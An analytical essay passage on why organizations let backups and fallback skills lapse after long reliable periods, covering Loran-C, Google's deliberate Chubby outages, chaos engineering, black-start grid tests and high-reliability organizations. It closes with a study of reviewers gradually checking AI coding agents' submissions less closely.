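Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports the chairman's statement that staff could lose pay or, in some cases, their jobs. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call obligations (ACMA, 2026). Optus companies had already paid more than $12 million in penalties for the 2023 outage. Penalties give a company a reason to take more care, but they don't help an engineer work out which of two approved methods is right.

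### Most departures from procedure do no harm

A serious objection to Snook and Rasmussen is that people depart from written procedures all the time, even in workplaces with excellent safety records, so investigators who look for departures after an accident will nearly always find some.

Airlines have unusually good evidence of how crews depart from procedure. In the 1990s Robert Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas began sending trained observers on ordinary flights, promising that pilots would not be punished for anything the observers saw. Airlines call this method a Line Operations Safety Audit. In results Helmreich published in the *BMJ* in 2000, deliberate departures from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory, made up 54 per cent of recorded errors, but only 2 per cent of them led to an unsafe situation. Mistakes due to a lack of skill or knowledge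 made up only 5 per cent of errors, but 69 per cent of those led to an unsafe situation.

These figures show that a departure by itself is a poor sign of danger. They are weaker evidence about emergencies, because the observers watched normal flights. A pilot may safely recite a checklist from memory hundreds of times, then omit a critical item when something has failed. Snook would also expect departures to look harmless in normal conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board has cited later audits in which crews who deliberately departed from procedure were about three times as likely to make other errors. Departures may cause errors, or less careful crews may be more prone to both.

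Erik Hollnagel, a critic of the word "complacency", goes further and argues that departures from procedure are necessary. The people who write a procedure can't foresee every shortage, interruption and conflicting demand, so staff constantly adjust their work to the conditions. These adjustments are why work usually succeeds, but occasionally they combine to cause a failure. Workers who want to slow down a railway or a post office without striking can follow every rule to the letter. At Optus, the call centre staff followed their script, but they would have done more good by ignoring it and telephoning an engineer.

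Hollnagel's argument is a good reason not to treat every departure from procedure as a fault. But adaptations may not all be equally safe, so an organization still has to decide which ones to worry about. It can't rely on whether the person meant to save effort or to be careful, since the Optus engineer who isolated the firewall was trying to be careful.

A departure from written procedure is most dangerous when other people rely on the old practice, don't know that it has changed, and won't find out in the course of ordinary work. A nurse who changes the order of her own tasks will soon notice if the new order is worse, and can change it back. But if she stops using the green forms that the pharmacy expects in a computer outage, she may not learn the effect until the computer fails, and the pharmacy may not know that she has changed anything.

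Sometimes the practice is better than the rule, and the organization should change the rule. The Black Hawk crews had a reasonable case for staying on a frequency their radios could use. The fighters' instructions already listed several types of aircraft that pilots could talk to only with their anti-jamming mode off, but the Black Hawk was not on the list.

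## When dropping a backup is a sound decision

An organization that never drops a backup will spend money and training time on some it no longer needs, leaving less for the others. But people often argue that a backup can be dropped because the primary system has not failed, and this is weaker evidence than it seems.

The US government used a version of this argument in its 2010 budget. The Pentagon had been paying two contractors to develop engines for the F-35 fighter, in case one design failed. According to the White House's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings*, the second engine was unnecessary because work on the main one "was progressing well". The White House also argued that competition between the two makers would save less than the second engine cost. An auditor could check the argument about costs, but the argument from good progress needs several more steps before it justifies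 dropping a backup.

### The argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The primary system has not failed for a long time.
2. It is therefore unlikely to fail.
3. If it did fail and there were no backup, the loss would be bearable.
4. Keeping the backup costs more than it saves.

Years without a failure are direct evidence for the first premise, provided the system's work and the definition of failure stayed the same throughout.

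The same years support the second premise only weakly. Twenty years without a failure rule out a yearly chance of failure above about 14 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard, but any lower chance remains possible. Records of similar systems elsewhere can narrow the range much further.

Years without a failure provide no evidence that an organization could cope with one, because it has not yet had to. An old estimate of how well it would cope can also become wrong during those years. A hospital may have worked out in 2010 that it could manage for a day without its computers, but have since moved its drug charts onto them.

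Judging the fourth premise requires estimates of the backup's yearly cost, the loss it would prevent and the chance that it works. In a period without failures, managers see only the cost, and the backup becomes less likely to work if nobody tests it.

### The keep-or-drop rule

A simple rule combines these quantities. Keep the fallback if

p × w × L > C,

where p is the chance that the primary system fails in a given year, w is the chance that the fallback then works, L is the loss that a working fallback would avert, and C is what it costs each year, including tests. L is usually less than the whole loss. If a paper system lets a warehouse ship half its orders, only the value of that half counts.

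Suppose a warehouse company's stock computer has run for 20 years without a long failure. The company spends $60,000 a year on a paper system that would have an 80 per cent chance of working in a long failure and averting a loss of $1.5 million. The paper system would therefore save an expected $1.2 million per long failure, so it pays for itself if the chance of one in a given year is above 5 per cent.

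| Yearly chance of failure | Source of the figure | Yearly value of the paper system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The supplier's claim | $12,000 | Drop |
| 2.4% | Jeffreys' assumption and 20 clean years | $29,000 | Drop |
| 4.5% | Laplace's rule and 20 clean years | $55,000 | Drop, narrowly |
| 13.9% | 95% upper bound from 20 clean years | $167,000 | Keep |

The clean record is compatible with every row. Even if p is 5 per cent, a company has a 36 per cent chance of going 20 years without a failure, and it would need 59 clean years to rule that figure out. The upper bound alone is a poor basis for the decision, because a company that always used it would keep nearly every backup. But when some of the failure rates compatible with the record favour keeping the backup and others favour dropping it, the company needs other evidence. If 50 other warehouses had used the same computer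 system for ten years and had five long failures between them, the rate would be about 1 per cent, and the company could drop the paper system. If they had 40, the rate would be about 8 per cent, and the company should keep the paper system.

The rule can also mislead when the fallback is in poor condition. Suppose p is 8 per cent and the paper system is worth $96,000 a year. If the company stops training people to use it and w falls to 37 per cent, its value falls to about $44,000, less than it costs. Managers could then use the results of their own neglect as a reason to drop the system. They should also work out what it would be worth after repair.

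Finally, the rule gives a dollar lost in a disaster the same weight as a dollar spent on upkeep. A company should give the loss more weight if it would cause bankruptcy, and so should a hospital if patients could die.

### The cost of rebuilding

Dropping a backup can be hard to reverse, because the trained staff may leave and the equipment may be scrapped. A company that keeps its backup for another year can still drop it then.

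Suppose the warehouse company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that p is 2 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. The average is 4.4 per cent, so by the simple rule dropping the paper system saves $7,200 a year. But the supplier will publish failure figures next year that will show which value is right, and rebuilding the paper system would cost $400,000. If p turns out to be 10 per cent, the system is worth $60,000 a year more than it costs, so rebuilding it would be worthwhile over ten years. Dropping it now therefore saves $7,200 but adds an expected rebuilding cost of $120,000 (30 per cent of $400,000). The company should wait a year, though waiting would only cost it money if no new figures were coming.

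### Loran-C

Ships and aircraft using Loran-C found their position from tiny differences in the arrival times of radio pulses from several stations on land. The system dated from 1957, and the US Coast Guard ran 24 stations. GPS, which uses satellites, is more accurate, but its signals are weak and easy to jam. Phone networks and other infrastructure also get precise time from GPS, and eLoran, an upgraded form of Loran, could supply that too.

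In 2006 the Department of Transportation commissioned a review from a team led by Bradford Parkinson, the first chief architect of GPS. The team unanimously recommended finishing eLoran and running it for 20 years as the national backup to GPS (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009, *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran*). The upgrade to eLoran was about 70 per cent complete and had cost $159 million. The government adopted the recommendation in March 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security announced it in February 2008.

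About a year later DHS cut the system's funding to zero. Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009) quotes a DHS spokesman who called Loran-C "antiquated", and reports expected savings of $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The White House said Loran-C was obsolete and, in its current state, no use as a backup for GPS. It added that several agencies had their own backups and that the government could still build a national one later.

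Congress allowed the closure of Loran-C if the Coast Guard certified that it would not make navigation at sea less safe and DHS certified that nobody needed the stations to back up GPS. Both did so. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) announced that the stations would start going off the air on 8 February 2010 and that all would be silent by 1 October. It also disclosed that DHS was still working out whether critical infrastructure needed a national backup for precise time, even though DHS had already certified that the stations were unnecessary.

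Officials defended dropping Loran-C mainly by pointing to its small number of users and the other backups that agencies already had. They did not argue that GPS was safe because it had never failed. Parkinson and colleagues had also heard about those backups, but found that each agency had studied only its own users. No single group of users could justify the cost of eLoran, although all of them together might, and no agency had a clear duty to act for them all.

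The government's years of hesitation helped keep the number of users low. Manufacturers had switched to GPS by the early 1990s, and nobody was likely to build or buy eLoran receivers until the government committed to the signal. The team warned that "no decision is a terminate decision". Officials then gave low use as a reason to close the system.

The government had also seen, on a small scale, what losing GPS could do. Shortly after the team reported, Navy technicians in San Diego switched on a test signal that blocked GPS around the harbour and city for about three hours. It shut down two mobile phone base stations, degraded more than 150 others, and disrupted the system ships use to avoid collisions. Nobody was hurt. Tracing the signal would have taken about 36 hours, and the analysis wrongly pointed to an island across the bay from the real source.

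The claimed savings of $190 million also appear overstated. That figure is close to what five years of operation would have cost, so it appears to leave out the cost of decommissioning the stations, which the Coast Guard had estimated at $146 million.

### Applying the rule to Loran

The *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) by CISA, the DHS agency responsible for infrastructure security, cites an estimate that a 30-day loss of GPS would cost the US economy $1 billion a day. In Parkinson and colleagues' worst case, eLoran would have cost $57 million a year for the first five to eight years. The table shows how likely an outage would have to be each year for eLoran to be worth that cost, assuming that a three-day outage also costs $1 billion a day.

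| Share of the loss that eLoran averts | 30-day outage | 3-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| A tenth | 1.9% | 19% |
| A hundredth | 19% | Never worth it |

GPS had been fully operational for about 15 years when Loran-C closed, but 15 years without a failure rules out only a yearly chance of failure above about 18 per cent. The decision therefore depended much more on how long an outage might last and how many people would own a receiver. CISA says that backup services in general don't reduce risk if users don't adopt them. Closing the system was easy to defend because almost no one used an eLoran receiver, but it would have been much harder to defend if receivers had been built into ordinary GPS equipment, as the team proposed.

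Parkinson and colleagues also expected eLoran to discourage people from jamming GPS, because jamming would achieve less. If they were right, keeping eLoran as a backup would have made GPS less likely to fail, a benefit the simple rule leaves out.

### Was closing Loran-C a mistake?

In June 2026, congressional staff wrote in a memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026* (2026), that the United States "currently lacks a backup or alternative to GPS". Under a 2018 law, the Secretary of Transportation was supposed to set up a land-based timing backup. By 2024 the department had awarded $7.2 million to nine companies for field tests of possible systems, and in March 2025 the communications regulator opened an inquiry. Lisa Dyer, an industry representative, replied at the hearing that companies already sell services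 that complement GPS (*Summary of Testimony of Lisa Dyer*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because those services cover only paying customers and a national backup would cover the whole country.

Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) reports that China, South Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia kept their Loran systems, unlike the United States, and that Britain is leading a return to eLoran in the West. In the United States, the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation campaigns for a land-based backup. Three retired senior officials on its board argue in RNTF's *Decades-old budget lies still harming National Security* (2026) that budget claims made in the 2000s still harm national security. RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases in October but gave no details.

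Mason, Bonomo and colleagues make the best case for the closure in *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, a study by the research organization RAND for DHS. They found the cost of losing GPS "surprisingly low" once they allowed for how people would adapt, for example by using other equipment or navigating by sight. They concluded that government spending on a GPS backup appeared unwarranted. Breaking Defense (2021) reports their view that plausible threats would last days at most, and that nobody can accurately determine how likely an attack is to succeed. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on a small L, which cannot be estimated from a period without failures.

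Not everyone accepted the study. Inside GNSS's *Washington View* says it runs counter to other recent government reports, and according to GPS World, a committee of telecommunications executives urged the White House to fund a national timing network.

The closure of Loran-C seems to have been harmless for pilots, at least. The Department of Transportation had decided that they had enough other aids, including radio beacons and instrument landing systems on the ground. Ten years later, CISA reported that the Federal Aviation Administration could keep flights safe during a GPS disruption, though at reduced capacity. Loran-C would have been an extra backup for pilots. They also use instrument landing systems on ordinary flights, so a fault in one is less likely to go unnoticed.

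The United States has had no nationwide loss of GPS in the 16 years since it gave up Loran-C, so it has kept the savings. That doesn't prove the decision was right, because with a 2 per cent chance of such a loss each year, the country would still have had a 72 per cent chance of avoiding one for all 16 years.

### Celestial navigation

Mason and colleagues objected to a new national backup but wanted people to maintain older fallbacks, such as plotting a course by hand. The US Navy had dropped one of these fallbacks, using a sextant to work out a ship's position from the angles of the stars.

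Accounts differ on when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that the Academy cut its full course in the late 1990s as outdated. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, dates the Academy's decision to 2006 and says that the Navy's university training programme had stopped teaching the subject in 2000. The Academy probably cut the full course first and the remaining lessons later. The Navy had an obvious reason to stop, since GPS is easier to use and far more precise than a good star sight, which gives a position to within about 1.5 miles.

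Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* reports that the Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and that the Academy followed in 2015 at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the service. Newspapers stressed the threat of cyberattacks, but Arneson writes that these are not the most likely cause of a failure and also lists electrical faults and satellite malfunctions. He cites no accident caused by the missing skill. The Navy seems to have restored the training because it reassessed the danger, before a failure forced it to.

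The restored training consists of three hours of classroom teaching inside a larger navigation course. Ocean Navigator points out that it does not cover the core work of a celestial navigator. The lessons take so little time that even a small benefit could justify them, but they may also add little to an officer's chance of finding a ship's position alone. The Navy has made the subject a formal requirement, which protects it from the next round of cuts. An inspector could still mistake an officer who has attended the lessons for one who can do the work.

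Rebuilding the skill of celestial navigation was fairly easy for the Navy because another institution had kept it. Defense One (2015) reports that the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, helped the Navy. The Coast Guard Academy could have offered less help because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, it had dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008. An organization that plans to give up a skill should find out whether anyone else is keeping it, and whether they plan to give it up too.

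### Telling a decision from neglect

People usually accuse an organization of complacency after an accident. Anyone can check beforehand whether the organization decided to drop a backup or merely let it lapse, by looking for four things in writing.

The first sign of a sound decision to drop a backup is a named person who made it. When a yearly drill slips to every second year and then stops, often nobody has decided to end it. The closure of Loran-C meets this criterion, because Congress required two certifications and a rear admiral, Kevin Cook, signed the notice.

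An organization that drops a backup should also state what a failure would cost without it and who would bear that cost. The Coast Guard's notice contains no such figure, though officials can produce one. *Surveillance/Positioning Backup Strategy Alternatives Analysis* (2007), which examined how to back up GPS for tracking aircraft, included lifetime costs, a safety comparison and an independent assessment.

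The third item is a fresh estimate of the chance of failure, with its source and the probability at which the decision would change. "It has never failed" is not an estimate. The Loran-C notice gives no probability either, though according to RAND nobody could have given an accurate one. Even then, whoever makes the decision can state how likely a failure would have to be for the backup to be worth keeping, and others can argue about whether it is that likely.

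Finally, a sound decision has a review date, set early enough that the organization can still reverse it cheaply. DHS promised to keep studying whether the country needed a timing backup but set no date, and the stations were due to close within nine months.

A decision that has all four can still be wrong, but someone can find the error and correct it. The warehouse company could record its decision in half a page. The operations director is dropping the paper system on 1 January. A long failure without it would cost an extra $1.5 million. Based on 500 years of combined experience at other sites, the yearly chance of such a failure is about 1 per cent, which is below the break-even point of 5 per cent. The forms and radios will stay in storage until the director reviews the decision in three years.

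## Replacing the missing experience of failure

An organization that never needs its backup can deliberately create situations that require it. Software companies have gone furthest with this, partly because they can usually switch a system back on within minutes.

### Google's planned outages

Google's computers use a service called Chubby to agree on matters such as which machine in a group is in charge. Burrows (2006) described the first version, which put availability and reliability ahead of speed. Some installations each served tens of thousands of client machines. Burrows noticed that Google's developers rarely considered that Chubby might fail. One team had built a system in which hundreds of machines spent tens of minutes recovering whenever Chubby switched to a new lead computer.

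Google later ran a global version of Chubby, with copies in different parts of the world. It failed so rarely that teams built services that could not work without it, and the public noticed when it did fail. Chubby was the primary system here, and the fallback was each service's ability to work without it, which many services lacked.

Google's engineers now switch the global Chubby off deliberately, and they use its availability target to decide when. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company usually sets such targets by the quarter and checks progress weekly or even daily. If the target is 99.99 per cent, Chubby may be down for about 13 of the quarter's roughly 130,000 minutes. The engineers take it down only if real failures have not used up those 13 minutes, so that it meets its target without greatly exceeding it. Other teams still get the availability Google promised them,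 and a team that has just made its service dependent on Chubby discovers the dependency within months, while its engineers still remember the code.

The outages also reveal promises that a team cannot keep. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) states that a service can be no more available than the things it cannot run without. Suppose a team promises 99.99 per cent availability but relies on a service that promises only 99.9. That service can be down for 130 minutes a quarter, ten times the downtime the team has allowed itself, and still meet its target. Nobody notices the mismatch as long as that service does much better than it promised.

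Planned outages make people use the fallback, which they otherwise do less often as the primary system becomes more reliable. In the earlier example, the fallback developed a fault once in 20 years and people needed it only once in 100 years, so it was broken five out of six times they needed it. If the organization plans one outage a year and repairs any faults promptly, that share falls below 5 per cent.

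Google's engineers say that the outages expose unreasonable dependencies soon after teams add them. They have not published figures on how many they found or whether real failures of Chubby now do less harm, so the case for the method depends on their account and the arithmetic.

### Breaking running systems on purpose

Engineers call the general method fault injection, or chaos engineering. Netflix popularized it in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when staff were available to respond.

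In a careful experiment, engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of films customers start each second. They then predict that this number will hold steady if a certain part fails, because without a prediction they could count almost any result as a success. Finally, they break that part for a small share of customers and compare them with everyone else.

Tests can also simulate partial faults, such as slow replies and half-working connections. These can do more harm than a complete stop, because many fallbacks take over only after a clear sign of failure. In the Optus outage, the failed network still appeared to be available, so a test that simply cut the phones' signal would have missed the problem.

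Tests of this kind can cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, its operators were running a live test of a fallback. They wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could drive the cooling pumps for the minute or so that the diesel generators needed to start. This was a sensible thing to test, but the reactor was unstable, the operators had disabled some of its safety systems, and its design had serious flaws that they did not fully know about.

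Engineers limit the danger of a deliberate failure by starting small, deciding in advance at what reading they will stop the test, and postponing it if the system is already in trouble. They also need a way to restore service quickly, as Google can by restarting Chubby, its lock service. A hospital that cuts its own power to test the generator can't reverse the harm to a patient whose ventilator stops, but it can begin with one building, after charging the battery units and placing a nurse beside each ventilator.

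Announcing a test makes it safer but less informative. If ward staff know the date, somebody will look for the paper forms the day before. An organization can announce the first few tests, then stop announcing them once the obvious faults are gone. If tests are frequent, staff may mistake a real failure for another drill, much as Nokia's engineers mistook the first alert in the Optus outage for a side effect of their own work.

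Fault injection also covers only the faults that someone has thought of. Chaos Monkey picks servers at random, which helps a little because engineers can't quietly spare the server they are worried about, but it doesn't simulate other kinds of failure, such as a flood.

### Training people on automation that fails

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail in training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some participants saw the aid fail a few times during training.

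The experimenters recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. The 1993 experiment on complacency had no such standard. People generally checked too little. Those who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but still too little.

The aid also gave a false diagnosis, as a test of who would act on it. Participants who acted on the false advice, which is called a commission error, tended to check especially poorly. Some participants who checked poorly did not make the error, however, and with so few participants the experiment is weak evidence that the training prevents it.

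A related experiment suggests that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey also studied 24 participants. In training, some of them experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The first group then watched for faults more carefully and missed fewer of them. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they followed false ones just as often. A nurse who has practised working without the screens may therefore be no better prepared for screens that show the wrong dose.

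Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people's behaviour more than its good performance did, which is encouraging for training that exposes people to failures. But more checking does not always help. Some people who followed the aid's wrong advice had looked at the readings that contradicted it, and either discounted them or failed to take them in. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias towards automated advice, in individuals or in teams.

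None of these experiments shows how long the benefit lasts. In the driving experiment described earlier, trust was recovering ten seconds after a failure ended, so a single day of simulated failures may not keep anyone alert for years. An employer could find out by testing some staff three months after the simulation and others after a year.

### Restarting a dead power grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. If a whole grid loses power, engineers rely on a few black-start plants, which can start without outside power. Many are hydroelectric, since a small battery or diesel engine is enough to open the water gates.

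A black-start plant first supplies a small part of the grid, called an island, and provides the power to start a larger station. The engineers then reconnect customers in blocks, because supply and demand must match at every moment. Adding 30 megawatts of demand to an island that produces 100 disturbs it severely but would barely affect a national grid. Once the islands are steady, the engineers join them.

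Grid operators very rarely need black start, which means restarting power plants without electricity from the grid, but regulators require tests of it. American reliability standards and a 2017 European regulation both require a test of each black-start plant at least every three years. Black start is therefore a good case for studying whether a backup that people test also works when they need it.

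#### Texas, 2021

In February 2021 a severe freeze struck Texas. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half the highest winter demand the Texas grid had met by then. Operators cut off customers to keep the rest of the system running, in the largest deliberate disconnection in American history. At the worst moment, the grid was less than five minutes from when more plants would have shut down automatically, which could have blacked out the whole system.

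The grid survived, so nobody had to attempt a black start. But the investigators found that some of the black-start plants were unavailable during the storm, and the Wall Street Journal reported that May that nine of the 13 main ones had had problems at some point. Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts* explains that the regulator later followed the storm inquiry's recommendation to study how available these plants would be in extreme cold.

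A backup plant's successful start on a mild day is weak evidence that it will start in a freeze, which can disable the grid and its backup together. Suppose a grid has five black-start plants, each with an 80 per cent chance of starting. If they fail independently, the chance that none will start is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if a freeze has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off the gas supply that all five share, the chance that none will start in that freeze is at least 1 in 10. Testing each plant separately would not reveal this shared risk.

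#### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power after rising voltage caused one group of generators after another to disconnect, and this time operators needed their black-start plants.

During the April 2025 blackout, Portugal had two power plants meant to start without electricity from the grid. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reported that both failed at first. One started at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the blackout, and the other at 17:26, nearly five hours after it. Power from Spain reached the Portuguese grid at 18:36, and operators had restored the whole transmission network by 00:22.

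The Spanish plan divided the country into seven zones, with islands built around hydroelectric plants. *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, the public version of the Spanish government's inquiry, found that several plants required to start on their own could not do so stably. They joined the system only after power arrived from another island, which slowed the restoration. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final European report, lists six areas where attempts to build an island from local plants failed, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia.

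Other attempts succeeded, and Power Peak Digest counts eight black-start islands running in Spain by 15:30. France was supplying power across the border 11 minutes after the blackout, and Morocco about 20 minutes after that. By seven the next morning, 99.95 per cent of supply was back, and experts praised the speed of the recovery. But the three main islands all relied on France or Morocco. If the blackout had spread to those countries too, the failed starts would have mattered much more.

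It is hard to tell how far better testing would have helped, because the public version of the Spanish report redacts the details of individual plants. The tests were too easy if the plants that failed had recently passed them, but if nobody had tested those plants, the rule was not working. The Spanish government proposed adding penalties for plants that fail to provide the service and allowing newer technologies to provide it.

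Several of the other problems would not have appeared in a test of a single plant. Distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely and had to send crews by road. Voice links failed at distribution companies and power stations. Solar panels, which operators could neither monitor nor control, made some islands unstable when power returned to the panels' lines. A restoration plan that suited a grid with little solar power could have gone out of date without any change to the black-start plants.

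An automatic defence worked as designed on 28 April but did not help. When generation falls short, relays in Spain and Portugal disconnect customers in stages to restore the balance between supply and demand. The relays did this, but the grid was suffering from excessive voltage. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, disconnecting customers may have made matters worse, since lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Testing the relays would not have revealed this weakness, because they were working properly. Someone would have had to ask what kinds of failure the defence could not stop.

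ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) includes recommendations on testing and black-start capability. According to Power Magazine, the experts want realistic tests every three years, including tests of whether a plant can keep an isolated section of the grid stable, as well as joint exercises for grid companies and power stations. Digital Substation adds that a plant should repeat the test after any significant change to its voltage controls or protection systems. A minimum of one test every three years already existed, so the important changes are the more realistic tests and the extra test after a modification.

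Even so, a test every three years yields only ten results in 30 years. If all ten succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the 95 per cent standard used earlier. Operators can learn more by pooling results from similar plants, or by testing more often where a test start is cheap. By the λT/2 formula, shorter intervals also reduce average unavailability, up to the point where the tests themselves do harm.

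### Organizations that stayed careful

Long periods of success do not seem to lead every organization into neglect. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work but had very few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Researchers came to call them high-reliability organizations.

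On an aircraft carrier, sailors walk the flight deck in a line, looking for loose objects that a jet engine could suck in. Even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. On the USS Carl Vinson, a seaman once reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. The crew sent all airborne planes to land bases until they found the tool, and the next day his commanders praised him at a formal ceremony. Many employers would have reprimanded him for causing an expensive interruption when no accident had happened, and their other staff would have learned to keep quiet.

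Sailors leave an aircraft carrier every few years. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that this turnover kept the crew training continuously, though it might be expected to erode their skills. Experienced sailors repeatedly had to explain their methods to newcomers, whose questions helped keep those methods under review.

Nuclear plant operators cannot learn by having accidents, so they rehearse them. American reactor operators typically spend about one week in every five or six in training, much of it in a full-size simulator of their own control room. There they can practise responding to a broken coolant pipe even if their plant has never had one.

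The psychologist Karl Weick explained in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987) why the work of maintaining reliability is easy to undervalue. He called reliability a dynamic non-event. It is dynamic because people keep it up by constantly noticing and correcting small problems, and a non-event because nothing happens when they succeed. An outsider who sees nothing happen may conclude that nobody is doing anything important and that the effort can safely be reduced. For example, if a backup generator starts at every monthly test, someone reading the accounts can't easily tell whether the testing was needed.

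Weick and his colleagues later described such organizations as preoccupied with failure. Their staff treat a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and a long run of success as a reason for suspicion. This is almost the opposite of the cycle at NASA, where each safe landing made the next exception easier to accept.

These organizations had advantages that most others lack. A carrier has a crew of thousands and a large budget. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at each nuclear plant, and the public fears reactor accidents enough to demand this. La Porte stressed the importance of such outside watchers. A district hospital with one maintenance engineer can't copy the staffing, but it can still encourage reporting, for example by thanking a porter who reports a missing torch.

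The carrier crews also used their equipment regularly, unlike the operators of an idle backup. A working flight deck may handle a hundred landings a day, and each one gives the crew evidence about their equipment and skills. The carriers' record shows that people can stay careful through years of success at something they do constantly, but it is weaker evidence about equipment that nobody has needed for ten years. The reactor simulators are more relevant because they present operators with demands that the plant itself does not.

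The Berkeley research also has a selection problem, the reverse of the one with Challenger. The group chose organizations that already had good records, and some of these may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented many close calls in the US nuclear weapons programme, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. The programme's own procedures had helped to cause some of them.

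One fire shows how much these habits depend on circumstances. The US Navy has trained sailors intensively in firefighting since 1967, when a fire on the carrier Forrestal killed 134 people. In July 2020 the amphibious assault ship Bonhomme Richard caught fire during maintenance in San Diego. It burned for more than four days, and the Navy scrapped it. According to the Navy's investigation, the crew had failed in 14 consecutive drills to get water or foam onto the fire within the required time. The drills had given the crew a fairly accurate experience of failure, but nobody with enough authority had acted on the results.

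The high-reliability studies disprove the claim that success must lead to neglect. They do not show that an organization can avoid neglect with few resources, or keep avoiding it once its routine changes, as when a ship goes into the repair yard.

### Learning from flights that go well

Airlines have too few accidents to learn much from them alone. In 2021 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, began promoting "learning from all operations". It argues that crews deal successfully with bad weather, late changes and minor faults on thousands of flights for every one that goes wrong, and that airlines record very little about how the crews do it.

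American Airlines has sent trained observers on ordinary flights to record what crews do well, such as discussing a likely runway change before the controller announces it. The observers also record threats and errors, which were the focus of the older audits that Robert Helmreich developed. This approach is strongly influenced by Hollnagel's view that work usually succeeds because of everyday adjustments. An airline that knows which adjustments its crews rely on can avoid removing them by accident, as it might if it shortened the time between flights when crews hold those discussions.

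Observing normal operations costs less than an outage and disturbs nobody, but observers learn about a fallback only when a crew uses it. Some fallbacks are occasionally used in normal service. Pilots on short routes abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt perhaps once or twice a year, and pilots on long routes do so less often. An airline can collect hundreds of these events by combining observations from all its crews.

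Airlines can give pilots more practice flying by hand by letting them switch off the autopilot on clear days with little traffic, and can record how well they fly. They still need the simulator for the rarest emergencies. There, an instructor can fail both engines without warning the crew.

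## When the reliable system is an AI and the fallback is people

People who worry about dependable AI often confuse two claims. One is that users stop checking an AI's work, or forget how to do it themselves, once the AI has worked well for a while. The other is that AI developers relax their own safeguards because nothing very serious has happened yet. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a hospital can let its manual skills lapse while its AI supplier carefully tests every release.

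### Checking an AI that is usually right

Software developers are convenient to study because the websites where they share code record every review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions from AI coding agents, programs that write code with little supervision. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews over up to seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent between people's first reviews and their latest.

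The reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of code from human authors fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. The typical AI submission did not get shorter either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. The suppliers updated all four main agents during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality and accept that the rise in approvals may have been rational. Even in the later period, reviewers approved the code in only slightly more than a third of their reviews.

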